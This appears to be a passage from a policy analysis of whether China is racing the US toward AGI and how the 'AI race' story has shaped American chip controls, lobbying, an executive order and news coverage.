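The most concrete result so far is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi called it an answer to the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the conference that a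 handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table.

Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania were among the countries that signed two weeks later (Fudan University, 2026). In early August the organization had not yet settled its leadership or governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), so it is too early to tell whether it will do more than hold meetings.

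Official Chinese writers object directly to describing AI development as a race. *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation*, a People's Daily article under the pen name the newspaper uses for its views on foreign policy, says "healthy competition" is inevitable. It blames Americans who think in zero-sum terms for restrictions on chips, investment and cloud computing, and warns of an "AI iron curtain".

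Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Beijing Review, 2026) describes a security dilemma, as Western critics of the race story do. In this account, American restrictions push China toward self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs tighter restrictions. Paraná accepts that the underlying rivalry is real.

Some Chinese commentators take that rivalry as permanent and look for ways to limit it. In Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), Zhang Yue thinks it is unrealistic to expect either country to stop competing in chips, frontier models or military technology. Zhang proposes "competitive red lines and a cooperation list", under which both governments would keep strict restrictions on military AI, chip design and tools for attacking infrastructure, and work together on safety, basic science and technical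 standards.

Zhang also asks how the two governments would classify a cyberattack that an autonomous AI system carried out across a border. It might be a malfunction, a crime or an act of state, and a government that misjudged it could retaliate against the wrong party. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed a shared vocabulary of risk, which would help in such cases. Agreeing on terms requires much less trust than agreeing on limits, and it commits neither government to anything.

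### What Beijing gains from this position

China is short of advanced chips, so it would gain more than the United States from a rule that no country may obstruct another's AI development. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese commentary, presents WAICO and American export controls as two rival paths for the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that China also benefits because developers around the world build on free Chinese models, which brings Chinese companies users and the Chinese government goodwill. WAICO's stated aim is that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and a Chinese company could accept that aim without giving up any model it wanted to build.

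Beijing had a receptive audience before WAICO existed. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) used almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 to compare how often researchers in each pair of countries collaborated or cited one another with the rate expected by chance, given each country's total output. The United States and China had drifted apart since the 2000s. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while a large group that included Brazil and Russia moved toward China.

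The American network was still much wider, with significant ties to 46 countries compared with China's 17. Countries whose researchers write papers together do not necessarily vote together, but the figures may help explain why Beijing addresses its diplomacy to developing countries.

Beijing's talk of cooperation does not show whether it is racing. A government that was behind and wanted time to catch up would talk this way, and so would one that mainly wanted to sell AI and use it in its factories.

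### What the government plans for

The Chinese government's plans for its ministries and provinces are better evidence of its aims than its speeches to foreigners. The most comprehensive plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It is meant to spread the use of AI across the economy, above all to raise growth and cope with demographic change. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

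Chinese references to AGI may be less ambitious than they sound in English, because the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says the Communist Party treats technology as a means to an end, with officials asking what it can do for their goals five years from now.

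Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. Two leading scientists, Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. If Beijing came to agree with them, a Chinese push for AGI might look like a robotics programme, and Americans watching for giant language models could miss it.

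A state project to build AGI the American way would need a lot of computing power in one place, and Transformer found no concerted move to centralize it. The government does steer where data centres go, and Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, describes "East Data, West Computing", a national project that aimed to raise China's computing capacity to 300 exaflops in 2025, or 300 billion billion calculations a second. But rival companies hold much of the capacity best suited to training. To make up for weaker chips, these companies would have to concentrate their computing more than any American laboratory does, which ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* calls difficult because they compete so fiercely.

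China's lack of a state project is weaker evidence that it isn't racing than it seems, because the American push toward AGI also comes from private companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the race to AGI is between US companies. A fair comparison therefore has to include what Chinese companies want and can afford.

### Money and chips

Chinese companies can afford to spend far less on AI than American ones. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against about $102 billion for four Chinese ones. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though these figures leave out much of the money that Chinese governments channel through investment funds. The four Chinese companies' spending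 was growing slightly faster than the American companies', by over 80% a year against 76%, but from such a low base that the gap in dollars was still widening.

Chips limit Chinese AI development more than money does. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, reporting on Epoch's November 2026 analysis, puts that at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

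Epoch's researchers estimated the site's power supply without relying on official figures, by measuring the cooling equipment in satellite images and working out how much heat it could remove. They checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators, and estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. These estimates could be wrong by a fair margin, but not by enough to eliminate a fourteenfold difference.

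According to Epoch AI's records, the Horinger data centre is now about as large as the world's largest AI data centre was in August 2024. Epoch expects it to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, fewer than Colossus 1 in Tennessee had in February 2025.

China has plenty of electricity, but Nvidia's newest chips do about two and a half times as much work per unit of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Even if it smuggled in ten times the usable memory that China will make in 2028, its output that year would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

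Nobody outside China knows how much AI computing power the country has. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at around 2.8 million H100 equivalents. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated 4.6 million later that year, counting smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent remotely. IFP also estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training AI.

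Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 is better evidence of whether China wants to race than its shortage of chips, which mainly shows that it would struggle to win. After Washington approved sales of the H200, China in effect blocked its import so that companies would buy Chinese alternatives, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A government that expected AGI within a year or two, and thought the winner would take everything, would want every chip it could get. Protecting Huawei makes more sense for a government planning over a decade or more. A large number of H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, and this inference would be weaker if China let them in.

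### Signs of a race

Xi has also called for China to gain a competitive edge in AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they are aiming for AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Alibaba and Meta among the established companies explicitly trying to build superintelligence. Talk of superintelligence in China has grown since late 2025.

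Chinese technology leaders' confidence goes up and down. In January 2026 they were playing down the chance of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model available, in early 2027, and Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long". Z.ai loses money and has to keep releasing new models to attract funds, so Tang had reason to sound optimistic. But American chief executives who predict AGI are also raising money, and few people take that as evidence that they are insincere.

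Chinese models are closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. On Chatbot Arena, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. IFP's broader estimate puts the American lead at about six and a half months. IFP estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in training computing should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese laboratories close roughly half of that gap by distilling American models, an accusation China's government rejects.

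If IFP is right, the narrow gap is poor evidence of an all-out effort, because a company that learns from a rival's model can stay close behind while spending much less. Distillation is also much better for following than for overtaking. Chinese models are further behind in some areas than in others. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, the model that alarmed David Sacks in July, was well below the newest American models at cyber tasks.

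Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American anxiety comes partly from mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements and Chinese resources for capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power cannot replace missing chips. China trains many AI researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. This is a good answer to people who think China is about to pull ahead, but it doesn't address the worry that China might try.

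The historian Niall Ferguson nevertheless sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, restrained only by money and physics (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026). Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, says in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that China is behind "but not by years". He sees no finish line and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if an American one reaches superintelligence, so the United States would keep its monopoly only if the advantage were immediately decisive.

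Ferguson and Wang could agree on nearly every fact about China and still disagree about whether to call it a race. In Ferguson's sense, two countries are racing if they build AI as fast as they can afford to, even if neither government is aiming for AGI.

### A fiction that could come true

Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) is about a narrower claim, that the United States and China are racing toward decisive strategic advantage. He regards that race as mostly an American construction. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he finds it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its lead indefinitely. But he disputes that China is already racing toward such a lead.

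He writes that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction." He fears that Americans who believe there is a race will start racing, and that China will then have to respond.

Some evidence suggests that American statements influence debate in China. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House released its plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at one meeting said this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark made to an American visitor, but it describes how talk of a race might help bring one about, as hawks in each country quote hawks in the other and people who favour caution lose arguments at home.

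Chip controls have probably influenced China more than words have, because they gave Chinese companies a strong reason to build their own hardware. UBS, a Swiss bank, expects domestic firms to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But Beijing wanted independence before the controls, and its 2017 plan already treated weakness in high-end chips as a problem to fix.

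The timing of Chinese interest in superintelligence doesn't settle the question either. That interest grew after years of American talk about a race, but also after ChatGPT, DeepSeek's success and very rapid progress in AI. The technology alone might have led any ambitious company to the same interest. Rapid progress is also a reason to treat the 2025 reports on Beijing's advisers with care, because people who doubted that AGI was near faced much less evidence against their view then than they do now.

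### What would settle the matter

Many of the facts that Americans cite as proof that China is racing would also be true if it were not. A government that wanted AI in every factory would also build data centres and power stations, subsidize chipmakers and praise its best laboratories. China's offers of dialogue are no better as evidence, because a country that is behind has reason to make them whatever it intends.

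A national target for AGI, with a date and a budget, would be strong evidence that Beijing had joined the race, as would an order for rival companies to pool their chips. Such a project would be hard to hide completely because satellite images would show a site many times the size of Horinger, though rented computing power abroad would be harder to trace. A ban on publishing the weights of the best models would be weaker evidence, since companies sometimes stop publishing weights for commercial reasons.

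The clearest sign that China is not racing would be if it accepted limits on its own largest training runs and gave outsiders some way to check them. A government would find that very hard to offer if it believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the rest.

A chip shortage may soon test whether China is racing toward AGI. The US Commerce Department has issued rules that make it much harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's best chips in countries such as Malaysia, and this kind of remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing. Tencent has already said that its model training will slow. If the shortage gets worse, the Chinese government will have to decide who gets the best chips. If it gave most of them to one or two laboratories, at the expense of the industries that the AI+ Initiative is supposed to help, that would suggest it had changed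 its mind about AGI.

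## How the race story has been used in American policy

American officials have cited competition with China as a reason both to restrict chip sales and to allow them, and both to propose rules for AI companies and to drop them. Because the same argument has been used for opposite decisions, it may not have caused any of them. Politicians often choose a policy first and then give the most persuasive reason for it, and in Washington few reasons are as persuasive as competition with China. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that this was an open secret there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If Sacks is right, the race story can affect policy even when the people telling it don't believe it.

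### Telling a cause from a slogan

Political scientists often use process tracing to find out why a government did something. They reconstruct a single decision step by step from drafts, memos, testimony and interviews, and ask what evidence each rival explanation would have left behind. If the race story led officials to restrict chip exports, for example, the people who wrote the rules must have believed it before they wrote them. Evidence that they didn't would rule out the explanation, but evidence that they did would prove less, because they may have had other reasons. A draft that someone rewrote after a warning about China would be much stronger evidence. Researchers then ask whether the decision would have been different without the story.

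The main study of the race story in American policy is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It argues that technology companies have used the story since 2017 to promote export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation, and that the story has made cooperation with China harder. Liu set out much of this argument in an article in Transformer, drawing on newspaper advertisements, company submissions, congressional testimony, interviews and other journalists' reporting. Liu accepts that some people who tell the story are sincere. The article has strong evidence about who told the story and what they wanted, but usually less about whether officials would have decided differently without it.

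### From Zuckerberg's testimony to the chip controls

Mark Zuckerberg testified in the Senate in 2018, after a scandal in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, he warned that if Washington restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, he had gone for a well-publicized jog around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government.

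Congress passed no general privacy law in the next several years. It probably would not have passed one even if Zuckerberg had never mentioned China. Congress had already failed to do so before anybody talked about an AI race, and the parties disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether it should let people sue companies.

The National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired, had more influence. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

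The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The podcast Computer Says Maybe describes the goal of beating China as a source of "effectively blank checks" for military AI. That is an exaggeration if Paul Scharre is right that AI takes up about 1% of the defence budget. Some companies have still done very well. Scale AI, whose chief executive warned a House subcommittee about Chinese spending, received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

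The commissioners had more success with export controls. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. Citing *Wired*, Liu traces the policy to a few people whose careers overlapped at the White House science office and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked on Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in the White House. Researchers who use process tracing look for connections like these because they show how an idea could have travelled from a research group into government. But the administration could also have hired these people because it already agreed with them.

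Officials also had security reasons. The Commerce Department said China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. A government could worry about this without believing that anyone would win an AI race, but such worries would more naturally lead it to block sales to particular buyers, as Washington had already done with Huawei and several Chinese supercomputing centres.

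The 2022 rules covered an entire country. Three weeks before they came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the new thinking at a conference held by the private organization Schmidt had set up after the commission closed. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. In this case the race story probably did change the outcome. Without the aim of staying far ahead, Washington might well have kept adding names to its list of banned buyers.

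The fear that China would reach AGI first is less likely to have caused the original controls. They came out a month before ChatGPT, and by Liu's account senior officials grew more concerned about AGI after that, although some of the people who designed the controls may have been concerned earlier. The fear could have influenced the later, tighter versions.

In January 2025, Axios reported that Biden's top officials returned to China in every background conversation. The passage, which Amadori and colleagues quote, describes them as "unusually blunt in private" about beating China, whatever they said in public about ethics, misinformation and jobs. This suggests they did not talk about China only to sell their policies to voters, though they were still talking to journalists about policies they had an interest in defending.

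### What senators heard

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on AI oversight. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted short passages from the 15 hours of testimony into themes. Leach found that industry witnesses put forward three ideas that senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were advancing the nation's values and interests by building it. Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism".

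William Dally of Nvidia asked senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party and wanted American AI to strengthen open markets and democracy. Rijul Gupta, whose company DeepMedia detects deepfakes, warned against copying China's regulations. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg had suggested nearly the opposite, that American rules would help Chinese companies that worked under different ones. A company that wants light regulation can cite China whether Chinese rules are strict or loose.

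Leach picked representative passages and did not count how often each idea came up, so the study can't show how large a part China played. The industry's share of the witnesses is also unclear, because Leach says 21 people testified but elsewhere counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants.

The quotations suggest that senators had other reasons for ruling out drastic measures. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, expected no pause in AI development because companies were in a "gold rush", which would have been true without Chinese competitors. Not all industry witnesses asked the government to stay away. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that a federal agency license the most powerful models. Congress passed no general AI law in those two years, but the hearings are weak evidence that the race story was the reason.

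### Campaigns against regulation

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was the first American proposal that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Opponents had also argued that the bill would hurt start-ups and drive companies out of the state, and they could probably have won the veto without mentioning China.

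OpenAI has long used the China argument in Washington. According to The New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch".

In its 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. It cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, put more AI into government and loosen copyright limits on training data. Trump's plan included the first two ideas and left out copyright. The overlap is poor evidence that OpenAI influenced the plan, because Trump had begun removing rules on AI on his first day in office, before OpenAI's submission.

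That spring, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Arbel and Tokson quote a trade-association leader who called the moratorium "important in the race against China" and a lobbyist who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow America down. Supporters ran advertisements with the same message. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, helped lead the effort to remove it even though she had said at a hearing two months earlier that "we want to win against China". Abiri cites her remark as evidence that both parties believe in the race.

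After Congress refused to override state AI laws, Trump tried to do part of this himself through an executive order in December 2025. A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The law firm Lathrop GPM (2026) treats his later order on frontier models as building on this one. Trump opposed AI regulation in general, so it's hard to say how much concern about China contributed to the December order.

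Companies have since spent far more on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. According to Transformer, it raised more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that it said would help China gain AI superiority. Meta set up two super PACs and also funds the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race.

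A related group, Build American AI, paid people to spread the message on social media. *Wired* reported that marketing agencies offered about $5,000 per TikTok video and supplied sample lines, one of which ended "I'm Team USA!" People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* repeats this report. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has its own reasons for saying that Americans invent the Chinese threat, but *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) also mentions the payments.

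Capelouto describes a newer use of the race argument, against people who oppose data centres near their homes. The head of the American Edge Project suggested that Beijing, unable to build as fast as America, was trying to talk Americans out of building. Experts told Capelouto it was far-fetched to think China was driving the opposition in any meaningful way. Chinese state media usually pick up American disputes already under way.

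This spending doesn't show that the argument works. Even if the companies' consultants thought voters cared most about electricity bills or jobs, they might talk about China because it makes their opponents look disloyal.

### The order that Trump postponed

On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. The draft was cautious, as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) explain in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. A developer could ask the government whether its new model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could voluntarily give officials and "trusted partners" up to 90 days' access before release to find and fix security weaknesses. The drafters added that nothing in that section of the order authorized a compulsory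 licence.

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and everyone else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, who no longer had an official post as AI adviser, had phoned him that morning to warn that voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier in the week and, according to Fortune (2026), had indicated that he would not oppose it.

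Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. According to Semafor, the opponents succeeded because they could appeal to staff in the vice president's office and the National Economic Council who favoured faster AI development, while OpenAI supported the order. PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied pressing for the delay.

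Other explanations for the postponement do not involve China. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that "doomers", people who expect AI to end in disaster, had wanted the order. People who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend the signing. An industry source questioned why the Treasury, which is not a cybersecurity agency, would lead the search for vulnerabilities. The Standard's *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) pointed out that a delay to a new model could also hurt companies' profits.

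Trump signed a version of the executive order on 2 June, without a ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found it nearly identical to the leaked draft. A comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identifies two notable differences in the section on reviewing models. The government would get up to 30 days' access instead of the draft's 90, and officials would have to consult the commerce secretary. Some people in the industry had wanted only 14 days.

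The draft changed after someone warned the president about China in a phone call, which is close to the strong evidence that process tracers hope for. But Sacks also warned him about licensing, and companies would have wanted a shorter review even if China had no AI industry. The China argument probably helped the objectors by giving Trump a patriotic reason for the delay. At most, it delayed the order by twelve days and shortened the government's early access to each model by two months.

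Supporters of the order used the same language. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by stating that America leads the world in AI because it refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation, and the draft that Trump rejected opened in much the same way. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that the delay could itself slow Americans down, since large companies may hesitate to use new models without knowing the risks.

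White House officials disagreed about what competition with China required. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), drawing on Politico, described three camps among senior staff, one of which wanted light regulation so that American companies could compete with China. Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign the order. Outside government, Steve Bannon and more than 60 of Trump's supporters had just asked for mandatory testing of advanced models. Trump still prefers voluntary arrangements. In October he announced an accord with the leaders of six large technology companies and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi summit progress* (2026).

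### The same story for opposite policies

Biden and Trump both said that America had to stay ahead of China in AI. In his farewell address in January 2025, which Abiri cites, Biden warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. Sacks cited the same rivalry to defend Trump's repeal of Biden's rules. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to keep China behind, while the Trump administration allowed some sales to keep China dependent on American technology.

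Both presidents believed the United States was in a race with China, so that belief cannot explain why their policies differed. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change on chips partly to American technology executives, who had earned as much as they could under the controls and wanted foreign markets. Officials had also changed their minds about what winning meant, as Sriram Krishnan's focus on market share shows. Rendall and colleagues see the decision to let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

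The race story seems to have mattered most in 2022, when it supplied the policy's aim, a lead as large as possible. It mattered less when companies added it to objections they already had, as in California. It may also keep some proposals from being taken seriously, but that influence is harder to trace because there is no record of bills that nobody introduced. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that talk of a race "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

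The treatment of Bernie Sanders gives some support to Ng's view. After he appeared with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Within days, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent, who had just rebuked Sanders, leading the American side. Talk of a race made cooperation politically damaging for an opposition senator, but it did not stop the administration from considering it.

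### Who pays the people making the argument

Several of the people who tell the race story would profit if Washington believed it. Liu notes that Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and that Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, gave $15 million to support JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after he published Situational Awareness. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

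Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, with $1 million each from Altman, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, among others. But donors did not all want the same policy, since OpenAI supported the May order that Zuckerberg reportedly helped to delay.

Critics of the race story have funders too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The article discloses both ties. The same foundation funded CSET, where some of the people behind the chip controls had worked, and RAND, which Liu names among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy. It paid for fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, and once gave OpenAI $30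 million.

The foundation has therefore funded both people who wanted to keep China behind in AI and people who think the race is a dangerous fiction, which makes it hard to dismiss either group as simply saying what its funder wants to hear. It also means that Liu, the journalist who described how a small network influenced the export controls, has ties to that network. This is a reason to check Liu's account against the *Wired* report and, when they become public, the officials' own papers.

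## What the press repeats and what the public thinks

Groups that pay for advertisements about an AI race hope the story will reach voters and change their minds. Researchers found it in only a small share of American news about AI. Pollsters find that most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but that most also choose safety rules when told these would slow development somewhat. The size of those majorities depends a good deal on who wrote the question.

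### Counting race stories

In an early study in 2020, the Georgetown research group CSET searched more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs had published between 2012 and 2019. It looked for descriptions of AI development as a race between two or more actors, which it called the competition frame, and noted why each writer or speaker used the frame. Most used it to explain the state of the world. Others used it to motivate a change in policy, and in the United States they were mainly from the technology industry, the Senate and the Pentagon.

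For *Contending Frames* (2021), also from CSET, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources. They counted an article if a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. They ran similar searches for descriptions of AI as a threat to jobs, as an economic gold rush and as a source of killer robots.

Of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020, 1,702 used the competition frame. The jobs frame appeared 688 times, the gold rush 670 times and killer robots 480 times. In 2020 the competition frame appeared about as often as the other three combined. But only 2.6% of the articles used any of the four frames, and even in 2020 the competition frame appeared in 1.3%. Most of the rest were business news and product announcements with no larger story about AI.

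Companies wrote some of the race stories themselves. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, carried 380, more than any other source, and with two similar services it accounted for about 30% of the total. Forbes came second with 230, and the *New York Times* had 105. By the study's rounded figures, the *Times* used the race frame in about 3% of its articles about AI, compared with 1% for PR Newswire, which published far more of them.

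The count is too high in one respect, because the frame covers rivalry between companies as well as countries. Race articles mentioned Google more than any other organization. In *RheFrameDetect* (2021), which describes a program for finding the same kind of language automatically, a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook and IBM in speech-processing competitions counts as an example of the frame, but a sentence about the US–China trade war counts only if it concerns AI.

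In another respect, the count is probably too low. Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 of the AI articles and found six that the search should have caught. They considered this a small number, but at the same rate, the search would have missed about 2,900 of all the articles without a frame, nearly as many as it found. The database also left out the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*, which cover Washington's China policy closely.

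The number of race articles grew over the period, but their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China's 2017 plan, then fell and levelled out. The plan therefore did not introduce the idea of an AI race to American newspapers. Specialist foreign-policy outlets later described AI in more varied ways, while general outlets converged on competition. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have influenced everyone else. The timing is consistent with this, but the study has no evidence that journalists at general outlets were following the specialists.

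Both CSET counts end before ChatGPT's release, and more recent studies of AI coverage have measured other things. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) used AI models to identify cautionary moral lessons in 8,924 articles about AI from several regions. The odds that an article in the *South China Morning Post* or *China Daily* contained one were less than half those for a North American article. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a research review, cites a study that found national pride and optimism in Chinese state-aligned media but almost nothing about risk. Chinese readers may therefore see fewer warnings about AI, although the two newspapers publish in English, partly for foreigners. Neither finding shows whether the Chinese press describes AI as a race more or less often than the American press does.

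### What happens when people hear about China

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes an experiment on the American public. Everyone in it first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning", with the United States and China spending billions on AI for weapons, surveillance and propaganda. One group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles:

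- a nationalist message that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, quoting a senior official of the National Security Council;
- a warning that an arms race could raise the risk of catastrophic war, quoting Elon Musk;
- the same warning about war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

The researchers then asked whether people agreed with two statements. One said the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other said it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05).

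Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27% but barely changing support for cooperation. The nationalist article hardly changed people's answers. There is reason for some caution about the Musk result, because the Hawking article gave the same warning about war and had little effect. People may have been responding to Musk himself, or the result may be chance, since testing three messages on two statements gave six chances to find an effect.

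A bigger limitation is that the comparison group had also read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of adding a little more of the race story, not the effect of the story itself. The nationalist article may have failed because it mostly repeated what everyone had just read.

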